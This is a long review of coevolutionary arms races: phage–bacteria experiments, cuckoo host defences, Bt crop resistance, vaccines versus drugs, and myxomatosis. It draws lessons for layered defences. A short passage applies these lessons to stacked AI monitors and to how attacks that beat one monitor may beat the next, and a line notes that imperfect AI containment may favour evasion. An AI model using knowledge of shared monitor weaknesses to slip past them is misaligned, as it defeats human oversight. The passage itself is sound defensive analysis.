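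The outcome also depends on how costs build up. *Epistatic Interactions Alter Dynamics of Multilocus Gene-for-Gene Coevolution* (Fenton and Brockhurst, 2007) gave host and parasite up to five genes each and compared three patterns, in which each additional gene cost less than the last, the same or more. When costs were low, the contest cycled through what the paper calls repeated arms races, in which escalation was followed by a crash. When the parasite's costs were high, it often lost its abilities completely, and the host kept one or two resistance genes. But cycles could continue even at high overall costs if the parasite's first genes cost little and only the later ones cost a lot. The pattern of the host's costs made little difference, probably because gene-for-gene models favour the parasite to begin with.

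Buckingham and Ashby, by contrast, report that across the wider literature, costs that rise ever more steeply usually lead to a single stable type. The two results come from different kinds of model. Fenton and Brockhurst count separate genes and leave out changes in population size, while much of the work on cost curves treats resistance as a continuous trait. A defender who knows only that costs rise steeply cannot tell from theory alone whether the contest will settle or cycle.

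### Escalation that became too expensive

The best evidence that costs can end an arms race in practice comes from the long experiment in which escalation between *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and its virus gave way to fluctuation. Hall and colleagues reported in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011) that individual types fluctuated throughout. They also tracked the viral gene for the tail fibre, which affects what the virus can infect, to check that the types were changing under selection.

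Dennehy points out that some populations contained bacteria that resisted every virus and viruses that infected every bacterium. These types did not take over, and average resistance and infectivity levelled off at intermediate values, which counts against the idea that the slowdown happened only because both sides ran out of better variants. Hall and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the growing fitness penalty for being a generalist. Their evidence is partly correlational, since fluctuation increased as the penalty for broad resistance grew, but their explanation fits better than a shortage of variants does.

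What each side gives up to improve can also determine what happens after one of them has won. In *High parasite diversity maintained after an alga-virus coevolutionary arms race*, Lievens, Kühn and colleagues (2024) studied a single-celled alga and a virus that kills it, in flasks from a 90-day experiment. In one flask the alga became more resistant around days 16 and 43, and each time the virus responded by infecting more types of alga. By day 67 some algae resisted every virus from the whole experiment, and the arms race was over.

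The virus still survived. Resistance slows growth in this alga, and earlier work had found that faster-growing susceptible algae remain at low numbers and the virus can still reproduce in them. Viruses from after the arms race differed in which algae they could infect, and the common types changed over time. Lievens and colleagues suspect a combination of fluctuating selection and chance. If complete resistance had not slowed growth, completely resistant algae would probably have replaced all the others and eliminated the virus.

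### What changes the balance of cost and benefit

A defence is worth more when attacks are frequent and less when resources are scarce. Researchers can therefore change the course of a contest by changing these conditions, without changing either opponent.

Lopez Pascua and colleagues grew six populations of the bacterium *P. fluorescens* and its virus in rich broth, and six in broth with a tenth of the nutrients. From each population, they isolated 20 bacteria and 20 viruses at each of six times and tested every virus against every bacterium, for a total of 14,400 pairings per population. Five of the six populations in rich broth showed escalation. In poor broth only two did, while in three others the breadth of resistance and infectivity rose and fell without a lasting trend. Generalists also appeared in the poor broth, but narrower types often replaced them.

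Plentiful food makes resistance less of a burden for these bacteria. It also allows larger populations, in which bacteria and viruses meet more often and resistance is more useful. The experiment could not separate the two effects, but in the model either effect was enough to turn cycles into escalation.

An earlier study of the same populations had missed the fluctuations. It tested whole populations of viruses, and a few generalists can make a population look broadly infective. Testing a developer's whole set of safeguards, or a pooled group of models, could hide changes in the same way.

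*Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution* describes a soil experiment in which coevolution shifted from fluctuation to escalation only with the most thorough mixing. Gómez, Ashby and Buckling tested bacteria from the start, day 9 and day 14 against viruses from day 9. In undisturbed compost, the day-9 bacteria resisted best, and stirring once a day did not change this. Both resistance and infectivity kept rising only with continual shaking in water.

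Shaking also raised the number of bacteria, so the researchers tried adding broth to ordinary compost. The bacteria became more numerous and more resistant on average, but the contest still fluctuated, so more bacteria alone were not enough to stop the fluctuations. The added food also reduced the number of viruses, which may be why it did not have the same effect as in broth.

Their simulations gave a similar result. When infection was unlikely in any one encounter, mixing moved the hosts from fluctuation towards escalation. When infection was likely, they escalated with or without mixing. The simulations showed no conditions in which mixing had the opposite effect. By this account, a defender that reduces the number of encounters suffers fewer attacks and makes broad, resource-intensive abilities less worthwhile for its opponent.

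Harrison, Laine and colleagues (2013), in *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps*, moved bacteria and viruses between rich and poor broth. Some populations switched broth at every transfer, some at every second transfer and some at every fourth, while others stayed in broth of average strength. Resistance evolved most slowly in the populations that switched at every transfer. Those that switched at every fourth transfer evolved faster than those in constant conditions, although their viruses ended with a narrower range.

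The time a new variant needs to take over may explain the difference. With viruses present, a resistant type took over the bacteria in rich broth in about 3.5 transfers, or some 26 bacterial generations. In poor broth, none took over within ten transfers. A rich spell of one transfer was therefore too short for a new defence with a fitness penalty to become established, while a spell of four was just long enough. Frequent changes can slow an arms race, but in this experiment they held back both the defender and the attacker.

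**Diversity among attackers.** A defence that seems general may turn out to be specific to one attacker when a second arrives. In *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution* (2022), Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues exposed *P. fluorescens* to two viruses, separately and together, for twelve days. The viruses' genomes differed at only a few places, and the second virus was probably a contaminant from an earlier laboratory experiment.

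The two viruses were similar, but resistance carried over in only one direction. About half of the bacteria that became resistant to the first virus also resisted the second, while none of the bacteria resistant to the second resisted the first. When the bacteria faced either virus alone, both sides escalated. When they faced both viruses together, the bacteria quickly became resistant and then stopped improving, while the viruses continued to improve.

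The viruses' advantage was still small. Across all three sampling days, 91 per cent of bacteria resisted the viruses of their own time when both were present, compared with 88 and 87 per cent when they faced only one or the other. But resistance was declining when the experiment ended. Castledine and colleagues suggest that single mutations rarely protect against both viruses, or that resisting both harms the bacteria too much. Their data do not show which explanation is right. The difference matters to a defender because better resources might offset the harm a defence does but would not make a narrow defence broader.

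### From costs and defences to the likely course

The table below combines the models and the experiments. Conditions such as food or mixing can move a contest from one row to another.

| Cost of improving | How widely defences work | Likely course | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or small compared with the gain | General, or broader with each addition | Directional escalation, up to any physical limit | *P. fluorescens* and its virus in rich broth, early on |
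| Moderate | General, or broader with each addition | Repeated escalation and collapse | Some populations of the same pair in poor broth |
| High | General | Stable equilibrium, possibly with the attacker ahead | The two-sided example at full cost |
| Greater than the harm prevented | General or specific | The defence disappears | Two-type gene-for-gene model |
| Increasing as defences become broader | Broader with each addition | Escalation first, then fluctuating selection | The long experiment by Hall and colleagues |
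| Complete resistance slows growth | General | The arms race ends, but the attacker survives on undefended hosts | Alga and virus |
| None needed | Specific | Fluctuating selection | Water fleas and their parasite |

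## Checking how several lines of defence affect one another

A defence can require few resources and work against every attacker, yet still leave the defender worse off because a later defence weakens. Cuckoos and their hosts are a well-studied case in which the cuckoo has to get past its host three times.

About 1 per cent of bird species never raise their own young and lay in other birds' nests instead. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how the common cuckoo does this. The female takes one egg from the nest and lays her own in its place in less than ten seconds. Her chick usually hatches first and, when only a few hours old, pushes the host's eggs and chicks out of the nest. The hosts then feed it for about five weeks. They could have prevented this by keeping the cuckoo away from the nest, rejecting its egg or rejecting its chick.

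In *Cuckoos versus hosts in insects and birds* (2011), Kilner and Langmore identify five types of arms race that occur both in birds and in the social insects that other insects exploit in a similar way:

- Weapons against armour. Honeyguides puncture their hosts' eggs, for example, and some hosts have evolved thicker shells.
- Stealth against exposure. The parasite sneaks up to the nest, and the host gets better at spotting it.
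- Mimicry by a specialist. The parasite copies one host, whose eggs then become more varied.
- Mimicry by a generalist. The parasite roughly resembles several hosts, which evolve markings that force it to specialize.
- Hiding. The parasite's egg is hard to see in the nest, and the host's own eggs become plainer, so that a foreign one stands out.

Hosts tend to lose the contests over stealth and hiding, but they can win the others.

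Kilner and Langmore also describe two opposite ways one line of defence can affect another. In strategy-facilitation, one defence favours the evolution of a second, while in strategy-blocking it relaxes selection on the second, which may then decay or never evolve. The idea of strategy-blocking comes from *Evolution of defence portfolios in exploiter-victim systems* (Britton, Planqué and Franks, 2007).

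### Defending the nest, the egg and the chick

Attacking a brood parasite at the nest often fails. *Advances in the Study of Coevolution Between Avian Brood Parasites* (Feeney, Welbergen and Langmore, 2014) cites a study of mockingbirds that mobbed shiny cowbirds, a South American parasite, during about 80 per cent of laying visits. The cowbirds endured the blows until they had laid. Common cuckoos rely more on deception. They look like hawks, which small birds are reluctant to approach. Some hosts learn to tell the two apart, partly by watching their neighbours, but cuckoos also come in a second colour, and hosts mob the rarer colour less often.

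Researchers test the next stage by putting model eggs into nests. In *Dynamics of evolutionary succession and coordination between opposite adaptations in cuckoo hosts*, Yang and Zhang (2024) did this with blue clay eggs and two related species in southern China. Oriental magpie-robins, which common cuckoos parasitise there, rejected 49 per cent of the eggs, while white-rumped shamas, which the cuckoos are not known to parasitise there, rejected 23 per cent. This fits the idea that parasitism favours rejection, but with only two species the difference could have another cause.

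Once a parasite's eggs resemble the host's, the host can either get better at telling them apart or lay eggs that are harder to copy. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, compared these two defences in three Zambian warbler species in which each female's eggs have their own colour and pattern. The researchers measured how much these colours and patterns, as a bird would see them, differed between females, then swapped eggs between nests to find how small a difference each species would notice.

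| Species | Variation between females' eggs | Ability to tell eggs apart |
|---|---|---|
| Tawny-flanked prinia | 0.65 | Crudest |
| Rattling cisticola | 0.46 | Intermediate |
| Red-faced cisticola | 0.38 | Sharpest |

The cuckoo finch, the parasite here, lays its eggs whether or not they match the host's clutch. When Spottiswoode and Stevens simulated this, varied eggs and sharp discrimination gave hosts about the same advantage. The reverse ranking is consistent with blocking, since a host that already rejects most foreign eggs gains little from a second way of doing so. But the comparison covers only three species, and the simulation for the red-faced cisticola used only seven real cuckoo finch eggs.

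Langmore, Hunt and Kilner showed in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection* (2003) that superb fairy-wrens in Australia reject cuckoo chicks, which biologists had long doubted any host did. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos easily get their eggs past the fairy-wrens, so the contest has moved from the first layer of defence, rejecting eggs, to the next, rejecting chicks. The fairy-wrens abandon about 40 per cent of the cuckoo chicks, and their main cue is a chick alone in the nest. The cuckoo has responded with chicks that look like the host's, according to *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield’s Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens* (2010).

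### When an early defence makes a later one not worth having

Davies's figures for reed warblers help explain blocking. A warbler that tries to reject a well-matched cuckoo egg picks the wrong egg 30 per cent of the time. Even when it picks the right one, it breaks on average half an egg of its own. The table shows how many of its own eggs a warbler has left to raise, on average.

| | No cuckoo egg in the nest | Cuckoo egg in the nest |
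|---|---|---|
| Accepts all eggs | 4 | 0 |
| Tries to reject | 3.6 | 1.75 |

Rejection costs 0.4 of an egg in a nest without a cuckoo egg and saves 1.75 in a nest with one. It therefore pays only if cuckoos lay in more than $0.4/(0.4+1.75)$, or 19 per cent, of nests. (Davies rounds 3.64 down to 3.6. Without the rounding the threshold is 17 per cent.)

Now suppose the warblers also guard their nests, and that guarding has no drawbacks. Rejecting eggs still benefits them overall only if at least 19 per cent of nests end up with a cuckoo egg. If guarding stops half of all attempts, cuckoos would have to try 37 per cent of nests to reach that level. If guarding stops 90 per cent, rejecting eggs doesn't benefit the warblers overall even if cuckoos try every nest. A very good first line of defence can therefore remove the whole benefit of maintaining a second.

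The same reasoning underlies a more general model in Britton (2009), in *Evolution in a host-parasite system*. Let $q$ be the share of nests that receive a parasite's egg. Britton's fitness formula implies that a defence pays when

$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{1-\theta}{\varphi\,(1-g)}$$

where $\theta$ is the share of its normal offspring that a defended host keeps when no parasite comes, $g$ is the chance that the defence fails, and $\varphi$ is the share of offspring it keeps when the defence succeeds. For the warblers, $\theta = 0.9$, $g = 0.3$ and $\varphi = 0.625$, which gives the same 19 per cent.

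Britton used the full model, which also tracks the numbers of birds, to ask why reed warblers reject eggs and not chicks, while fairy-wrens do the opposite. Cuckoos can multiply only until their hosts barely replace themselves. With the warblers' figures, egg rejection always does better than chick rejection before cuckoos reach that limit, so cuckoo chicks remain rare in warbler nests. Fairy-wrens gain more from abandoning a chick because the long Australian breeding season leaves them time to raise another brood.

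Hosts reduce a defence they no longer need. At Wicken Fen in England, the share of reed warbler nests with a cuckoo egg fell from 22 per cent in 1985 to between 2 and 6 per cent in 1995–1997. Over the same period, the warblers' rejection of badly matched model eggs fell from 75 to 25 per cent. Nests held fewer cuckoo eggs because cuckoos had declined, but a better first line of defence would have the same effect. Davies attributes the drop in rejection to flexible behaviour, because it was too fast for genetic change. A flexible defence can return when cuckoos do, but one whose genes have disappeared is less certain to.

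Even so, blocking is hard to prove. Feeney and colleagues point out that hosts may lack a defence for many other reasons, such as a nest too dark to see the eggs in or a bill too small to remove them. They also cite a 2007 experiment in which reed warblers abandoned chicks that took unusually long to leave the nest, so the standard example of a missing defence may be partly wrong. Britton found no fundamental obstacle to hosts having both defences if they breed fast enough and the environment supports enough parasites.

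Facilitation, where one defence helps another work, is just as hard to demonstrate, but there is evidence for it. Reed warblers accepted 97 per cent of well-matched model eggs, but rejected 56 per cent after seeing a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. By watching for cuckoos, a warbler can judge when rejecting an egg is worth the risk that the egg is its own. Two layers of defence that share information this way may both be worth keeping, even where each would otherwise make the other redundant.

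### Why so many hosts accept the parasite

Many hosts have no working defence. Dunnocks lay plain blue eggs but accept the cuckoo's spotted brown one. One possible reason is evolutionary lag, meaning that these hosts would do better to reject foreign eggs but haven't had time to evolve the ability.

The best evidence for lag comes from the brown-headed cowbird, which spread through North America over the past two centuries as people cleared the forests. Grassland birds that have long lived with cowbirds reject more cowbird eggs than forest birds that met them recently. Among the long-standing hosts, species that lose more young to cowbirds also reject more eggs, but the recent hosts show no such relation. Lag would also explain why 27 of 51 cowbird hosts in Davies's comparison accepted most foreign eggs, compared with 15 of 58 cuckoo hosts.

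Yet acceptance can also be the best response, as it is for reed warblers when fewer than 19 per cent of nests are parasitized. Mistakes about chicks can do much more harm. Arnon Lotem argued in 1993 that a host could learn to recognise its own young only from its first brood. If that brood consists of a single cuckoo, the host learns the wrong chick and later rejects all its own. At a parasitism rate of 20 per cent, this would happen to one host in five. The other four would benefit only when a later brood contained a cuckoo, which would happen a fifth of the time, and by then the cuckoo would already have destroyed the host's own brood. Eggs are safer to learn, because the host's own are in the nest beside the cuckoo's. The fairy-wrens' rule of abandoning a lone chick avoids most of the problem, because they don't need to learn what a chick should look like to follow it.

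The parasite may also punish rejection. Great spotted cuckoos and brown-headed cowbirds sometimes destroy nests from which the host has removed their egg. Biologists call this mafia behaviour. *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* (Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen, 2016) models it together with "farming", in which a parasite destroys a nest so that the host will start again and the parasite will have a chance to lay.

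Their model cycles. While few parasites retaliate, hosts do best to reject the first egg and accept only after an attack. Retaliation then pays, because a parasite that returns gets its next egg accepted. Once retaliators are common, hosts do better to accept at once. The threat is then unnecessary, and parasites that don't bear the cost of checking up on hosts take over. Retaliators and farmers do equally well when the share of hosts that accept at once is

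$$y = 1-\sqrt{1-\frac{\beta_M}{\beta_F}}$$

where $\beta_M$ and $\beta_F$ are the numbers of eggs that a retaliator and a farmer lay in a season. If retaliators lay three eggs for every four that farmers lay, that share is one half. The contest doesn't settle there, because any small departure grows into large swings. If rejecting an egg costs more than raising the parasite, however, all hosts accept and no threat is needed.

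Retaliation cannot explain every case in which hosts accept a parasite's egg. Davies notes that a host of the common cuckoo saves none of its own young by accepting, so it has nothing to lose by rejecting. Retaliation can explain acceptance only where host and parasite chicks grow up together. It is also hard to distinguish from farming, since the parasite destroys nests in both. One test is to remove the parasite's egg from some nests and leave it in others. Retaliators should mainly destroy the nests that lost the egg, while farmers should destroy nests that are too far advanced for them to lay in.

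Each explanation calls for a different response from the defender. If the defender is lagging, the gap should shrink with time. If mistakes are very harmful, the defender needs a more accurate test. If the attacker retaliates, the defender has to protect itself after rejecting an attack as well as before. Davies expects some hosts in nature to be lagging and others to be at equilibrium, so the cause has to be established case by case.

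### Where these contests end

A successful defence can make it look as if there is no enemy. Spottiswoode and Stevens found no parasitism in 211 breeding records of the rattling cisticola at their site, although the bird rejects foreign eggs and cuckoo finches probably parasitised it there in the past. The finches may have stopped targeting this species, or the cisticolas may remove the finches' eggs before researchers see them.

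A parasite that gives up on one host may switch to another. Many birds that no parasite now uses still reject foreign eggs, which one reviewer, Manuel Soler, took as a sign that parasites keep leaving well-defended hosts for less well-defended ones. Resistance in one place can therefore move attacks elsewhere. The continued rejection also suggests that an unused defence can last a long time, perhaps because it does the host little harm when there are no parasites. Switching can also split the parasite into separate lineages. The University of Cambridge describes bronze-cuckoos whose chicks differ strikingly according to the host that raises them, and treats these lineages as the first sign of new species.

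Other hosts go on accepting the parasite, as the dunnock does, or evolve tolerance, which limits the harm without stopping the attack. Magpies that raise great spotted cuckoos alongside their own chicks lay larger clutches, so that more of their young survive. Some cowbird hosts instead spread the risk over more, smaller clutches. Tolerance leaves the attack success rate high but puts little evolutionary pressure on the parasite to improve. It does not help a defender that must prevent every attack from succeeding.

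### Protection that comes from another species

Experiments on cuckoos would take too long to show a defence evolving, so biologists have tested blocking in smaller animals. Many insects carry *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that mothers pass to their young and that protects against some viruses. In *Addicted?*, Martinez, Cogni and colleagues (2016) asked whether fruit flies with this protection would evolve less resistance of their own. In an initial test, a virus killed more than 60 per cent of flies without *Wolbachia* within 15 days, but only about 5 per cent of flies with it. A version of the *pastrel* gene that protects against the virus became more common among survivors only when the flies had no *Wolbachia*.

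The researchers then infected six populations of flies with the virus in each of nine generations. Three of the populations carried *Wolbachia* and three did not. Resistance to the virus increased in all six, but the protective version of *pastrel* ended up less common in the populations with *Wolbachia*. The bacterium had slowed the evolution of the flies' own defence without stopping it. Martinez and colleagues warn that the long-term result could be "evolutionary addiction", in which flies that lose the bacterium have little resistance left.

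Adding one defence can strengthen another. Rafaluk-Mohr, Gerth and colleagues (2022), in *Microbial protection favors parasite tolerance and alters host-parasite coevolutionary dynamics*, let roundworms and a harmful bacterium evolve together for 15 worm generations, with or without a second bacterium that protects the worms. Neither group of worms became better at clearing the infection, but those that evolved with protection became better at surviving it, even after the researchers removed the protective bacterium. These worms also evolved to carry more of the protective bacterium when it was present, so they relied on it more.

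The parasite also adapted to the protection. Parasites from the protected worms grew better alongside the protective bacterium than parasites from the unprotected worms did, although both grew less well alongside it than their ancestor. The layer that provides most of the protection may therefore also be the one that attackers adapt to most.

### Testing each layer alone

Suppose a defender has two independent layers and each stops 90 per cent of the attacks that reach it. Together they let through $0.1 \times 0.1$, or 1 per cent, of attacks. If the second layer comes to stop only 50 per cent because few attacks get past the first, they let through $0.1 \times 0.5$, or 5 per cent.

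| Second layer stops | Attacks that pass both layers | Attacks that succeed if the first layer fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 50% |

The defender may not notice the decay. With 1,000 attacks a year, the intact layers let ten through. If attacks then fall to 200 a year while the second layer decays, ten still get through. The sign of decay is a fall in the share of attacks reaching the second layer that are stopped there. If few attacks reach that layer, this share is too uncertain to be useful, and the defender has to test the layer directly.

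To test the second layer directly, the defender has to remove or bypass the first. Biologists bypass a host's guard by putting a model egg into its nest, and Martinez and colleagues used an antibiotic to remove *Wolbachia* from their flies. Twenty test attacks can then distinguish a sound layer that stops 90 per cent of attacks from a decayed one that stops 50 per cent. If the defender treats six or more successful attacks as a sign of decay, it will misjudge a sound layer about 1 per cent of the time and miss a decayed one about 2 per cent of the time. If the first layer were left in place and stopped 90 per cent of attacks, the defender would need about 200 attacks for 20 to reach the second.

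A defender, such as a developer that puts one AI monitor behind another, should also test the second layer both with ordinary attacks and with attacks that have already beaten the first. Attacks that beat the first layer may be better than average at beating the second, in which case the layers were never independent and could let through 5 per cent of attacks without any decay. If the second layer stops 90 per cent of the ordinary attacks but only half of the others, it shares a weakness with the first, and restoring it to its original state would not help because it has not decayed.

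## Keeping a defence effective against an evolving opponent

A defender can restore a layer that has decayed, but it is better to slow the decay. Farmers and doctors have tried to do this for decades against insects and microbes that can evolve resistance within a few years. Their records are detailed enough to show what makes a defence last and which conditions each method needs.

### High doses and refuges

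The bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt, makes proteins that kill some insects and harm few other animals. Seed companies have put the genes for these toxins into maize, cotton and soya, so that the plants kill the caterpillars or beetle larvae that eat them. A toxin works by binding to a particular site in the insect's gut, and insects in which that site has changed can survive. Models published in 1997, soon after the first Bt crops went on sale, predicted resistance in as few as three years (Tabashnik, 2025, *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops*).

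Regulators therefore required farmers to follow a strategy based on how insects inherit resistance. An insect has two copies of each gene. Suppose one copy in 1,000 of some gene gives resistance. About one insect in 500 then has one resistant copy, and one in a million has two. The strategy works as follows:

1. Developers choose a toxin for which resistance is recessive, so that an insect needs two resistant copies to survive a full dose.
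2. They make the dose high enough to kill insects with one resistant copy as well. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) looks for plants that kill at least 99.99 per cent of ordinary insects. On such plants, only the one insect in a million survives.
3. Farmers plant a refuge of ordinary crops nearby. Many ordinary insects survive there, so a resistant survivor from the Bt field will almost certainly mate with one of them. The offspring have one resistant copy each and die on the Bt plants.

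Without the refuge, the few survivors could mate only with one another, and all their offspring would be resistant. The high dose is needed to kill insects with one resistant copy, because those insects carry nearly all the resistant copies.

The next example shows how much each part contributes. Let $R$ be the share of insects that grow up in the refuge, where all survive, and $h$ the share of one-copy insects that survive on Bt plants. Ordinary insects always die on Bt plants and two-copy insects never do. If the survivors mate at random, the frequency of resistant copies is multiplied in each generation, while they are rare, by about

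$$1 + h\,\frac{1-R}{R}$$

If $h = 0$, this factor is 1 and resistance hardly spreads. The table shows how many generations it takes for resistant copies to rise from one in 1,000 to half of all copies.

| Refuge | All one-copy insects die on Bt plants | One in ten survives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 | 6 |
| 20% | about 260 | 17 |
| 50% | about 1,000 | about 50 |

The pink bollworm, a moth whose caterpillars eat cotton, has five generations a year in Arizona. At that rate, the 260 generations for a 20 per cent refuge would take about 52 years, but 17 generations would take less than four. A slightly weak dose therefore removes most of the benefit of a refuge, and a larger refuge recovers only part of it.

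Refuges work better if resistance has drawbacks. Suppose that in the refuge, insects with one copy of the resistance gene leave a fraction $c$ fewer offspring than ordinary insects. Resistance then becomes rarer whenever $Rc > (1-R)h$. If $c$ and $h$ are both 0.1, $R$ must be more than one half. This condition can hold even when resistance isn't recessive, which may be why *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* found that refuges helped against dominant resistance.

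### What happened in the fields

*Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) covers the first 25 years of these crops and counts the response of one pest species to one toxin in one country as one case. A case qualifies as practical resistance when more than half of the insects in some population are resistant and the crop protects itself less well in the field. By 2020, 26 of the 73 cases were practical resistance, up from 3 in 2005. In another 17, the insects had become less susceptible but the crop still worked, and in the remaining 30, susceptibility had not decreased. Tabashnik counted 30 cases of practical resistance out of 80 by August 2024, and *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids* (2025) reports at least 31.

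The increase is partly due to farmers planting more Bt crops. Relative to the area planted, new cases were about as frequent in the second decade as in the first. A single resistant population counts as a case, so a toxin on the list may still work in much of the country. But resistance evolved quickly in the 16 cases known by 2016, with researchers finding it an average of 5.2 years after farmers first planted the crop.

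High doses seem to have helped keep insects susceptible, as the theory predicts. Thirty cases from the first two decades had enough data to check this. The plants met the high-dose standard in 9 of the 13 cases in which the insects stayed susceptible, and in none of the 17 in which they became less susceptible.

In India, where refuges were scarce, the pink bollworm moth became resistant to both toxins in two-toxin cotton in less than ten years. *Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm* (2019) describes shorter cotton seasons and destroying crop residues as now essential there. In China, resistance rose while refuges were scarce, then fell after farmers began planting second-generation seed to save money. A quarter of that seed had no Bt gene, so planting it created a refuge as a side effect.

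The United States used refuges for ten years and then switched to releasing sterile moths. A resistant moth that mates with a sterile one leaves no offspring, so the releases slowed the spread of resistance, as refuges had, without giving the pest anything to eat. Between 2006 and 2014 the programme released 11.4 billion moths in Arizona. From 2010 to 2018 researchers found no larvae in 86,413 cotton bolls, and in 2018 the government declared the pest eradicated.

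Australia and the United States also protected cotton differently against closely related bollworms. Neither country's first toxin reached a high dose against them. Australia required a refuge of 70 per cent, then switched to two-toxin cotton in 2004 while the insects were still susceptible to both toxins. The insects stayed susceptible, and Australia added a third toxin in 2016. The United States required a refuge of as little as 4 per cent, and resistance to the first toxin had appeared by 2002. Farmers there planted one-toxin and two-toxin cotton side by side from 2003 to 2010, and the American bollworm now resists both kinds. The species and farming conditions also differ, so the comparison cannot show how much each decision mattered.

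### Why vaccines outlast drugs

Six years after penicillin came into use, most *Staphylococcus aureus* samples from British hospitals resisted it, but most human vaccines have kept working for decades. In *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, Kennedy and Read (2017) attribute the difference to when vaccines act and how many targets they attack.

Doctors usually prescribe a drug after a patient falls ill, when the microbes are numerous and varied and can often spread to other people. A slightly resistant microbe that survives treatment a little longer has more time to infect someone else. A vaccine prepares the body before infection, so the microbes may never become numerous enough to produce a resistant mutant or to spread. In monkeys, measles vaccination cut the amount of virus at least a thousandfold.

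The HIV drug zidovudine helps to separate the effect of timing from the effects of other differences between drugs and vaccines. The virus routinely evolved resistance when patients with established infections took the drug alone, but healthcare workers who took it soon after exposure had about a fifth of the infection risk they would otherwise have had. Early use can help resistant microbes spread if they are already common.

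Vaccines also attack many targets at once, whereas a drug often blocks a single step in a microbe's chemistry. After a tetanus booster, a healthy person has about 100 different antibodies against the toxin, and the set differs from person to person. A microbe would need many changes to avoid all the antibodies in one person, and those changes might not protect it in the next person. In laboratory cultures, influenza viruses readily evolved resistance to single antibodies but evolved much less resistance when researchers used several together.

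Vaccine makers may have succeeded only against microbes that change little, as Kennedy and Read acknowledge, and manufacturers do have to update the influenza vaccine regularly. Kennedy and Read also exclude cases in which strains that a vaccine never targeted replace those it did. Someone who cares about the total amount of disease would count these cases against the vaccine, even if no strain had evolved to resist it.

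The vaccines that microbes have evolved to resist mostly lacked one or both advantages:

- Protection against hepatitis B depends almost entirely on one target made of nine amino acids, and any of several single mutations can alter it.
- Early vaccines against Marek's disease, a virus infection of chickens, kept the birds healthy but let the virus multiply and spread.
- Newer whooping cough vaccines contain fewer targets than the original one and may not stop infection. After their introduction, bacteria that lack one of the targets became more common in several countries.

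These exceptions fit the explanation, but when Kennedy and Read proposed it, they already knew which vaccines had become less effective. Predicting which new vaccines will fail would be a stronger test.

Resistance to a vaccine also seems to do less damage than resistance to a drug. *Why the evolution of vaccine resistance is less of a concern* (Kennedy and Read, 2018) reviewed six suspected cases of vaccine resistance and found that most of the health benefits of vaccination had lasted. One hepatitis B variant that seemed able to evade the vaccine could not infect vaccinated chimpanzees. Losses of chickens to Marek's disease continued to fall across the United States, partly because researchers introduced better vaccines. However, the Marek's strains that overcame vaccination cause more severe disease in unvaccinated birds. A defence that limits harm without stopping spread can therefore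 make things worse for those it doesn't protect. Imperfect containment of AI raises a similar concern, because it may favour evasion.

### The arithmetic of combined measures

Combining drugs can give a treatment some of the protection that a vaccine gets from its many targets. Suppose an infection contains $10^8$ microbes, and each new microbe has a chance of $10^{-8}$ of carrying the mutation that defeats a given drug. On average, each generation then produces

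$$10^8 \times 10^{-8} = 1$$

resistant mutant. If a second drug requires a different mutation with the same probability, a new microbe has both with probability $10^{-16}$. The expected number of double mutants per generation is

$$10^8 \times 10^{-16} = 10^{-8}$$

which is one in 100 million generations. If the microbes divided every 20 minutes, this would take nearly 4,000 years.

The calculation assumes that the two mutations arise independently and that a microbe with only one of them dies. Small departures from these assumptions shorten the wait enormously.

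| Situation | Average wait for a microbe that resists both drugs |
|---|---|
| Both drugs from the start | 100 million generations |
| Both drugs, started when there are only $10^5$ microbes | 100 billion generations |
| A single mutation, with probability $10^{-11}$, defeats both | 1,000 generations |
| One microbe in 100 already resists one of the drugs | 100 generations |
| One drug first, the second after resistance has spread | About one generation for each drug, plus the time resistance takes to spread |

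The third row describes cross-resistance, in which a change that defeats one measure also defeats another. In this example, such a mutation is a thousand times rarer than an ordinary resistance mutation, yet it makes the combination fail 100,000 times sooner. The last row shows why holding the second drug in reserve is a poor strategy. The microbes can evolve resistance to one drug at a time, which is much easier than evolving resistance to both at once.

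Drug combinations have worked well against HIV and tuberculosis when patients take all the drugs as prescribed. If a patient stops taking one, microbes that resist the others can multiply, and the infection then belongs in a lower row of the table.

Doctors can also give different drugs to different patients, which Kennedy and Read call a mosaic. A microbe that resists one drug gains an advantage only in the patients who take that drug, so resistance spreads more slowly, although a mosaic doesn't make resistant microbes less likely to appear. But mosaics and combinations can undermine each other. EPA (2018) lists growing one-toxin crops alongside multi-toxin crops among the causes of resistance in American caterpillars. Insects in a one-toxin field need only one change to survive, and their descendants then need only one more to survive in a two-toxin field.

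### The myxoma truce and how it ended

Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to kill rabbits, so in this case people wanted the attacker to win. The original strain killed about 99.8 per cent of the rabbits it infected. According to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, slightly milder strains dominated within two years, even though people kept releasing highly lethal virus. The milder strains still killed 90 to 99 per cent of infected rabbits, but more slowly, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus from the rabbits' skin and carry it to others.

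Over the following years, strains that killed 60 to 95 per cent of laboratory rabbits became the most common. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains that rabbits could control the mildest strains, so the virus didn't become harmless. A strain spread best if it was harmful enough to overcome the rabbit's immune system for a while but didn't kill the rabbit quickly.

Meanwhile, the rabbits became more resistant. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* reports that after each yearly outbreak, the same mild strain killed a smaller share of wild rabbits. A separate release in France, which spread the virus through Europe, also led to milder strains and more resistant rabbits. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* found that the virus there had evolved by different genetic routes than in Australia,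 so the similar outcome did not depend on one lucky mutation.

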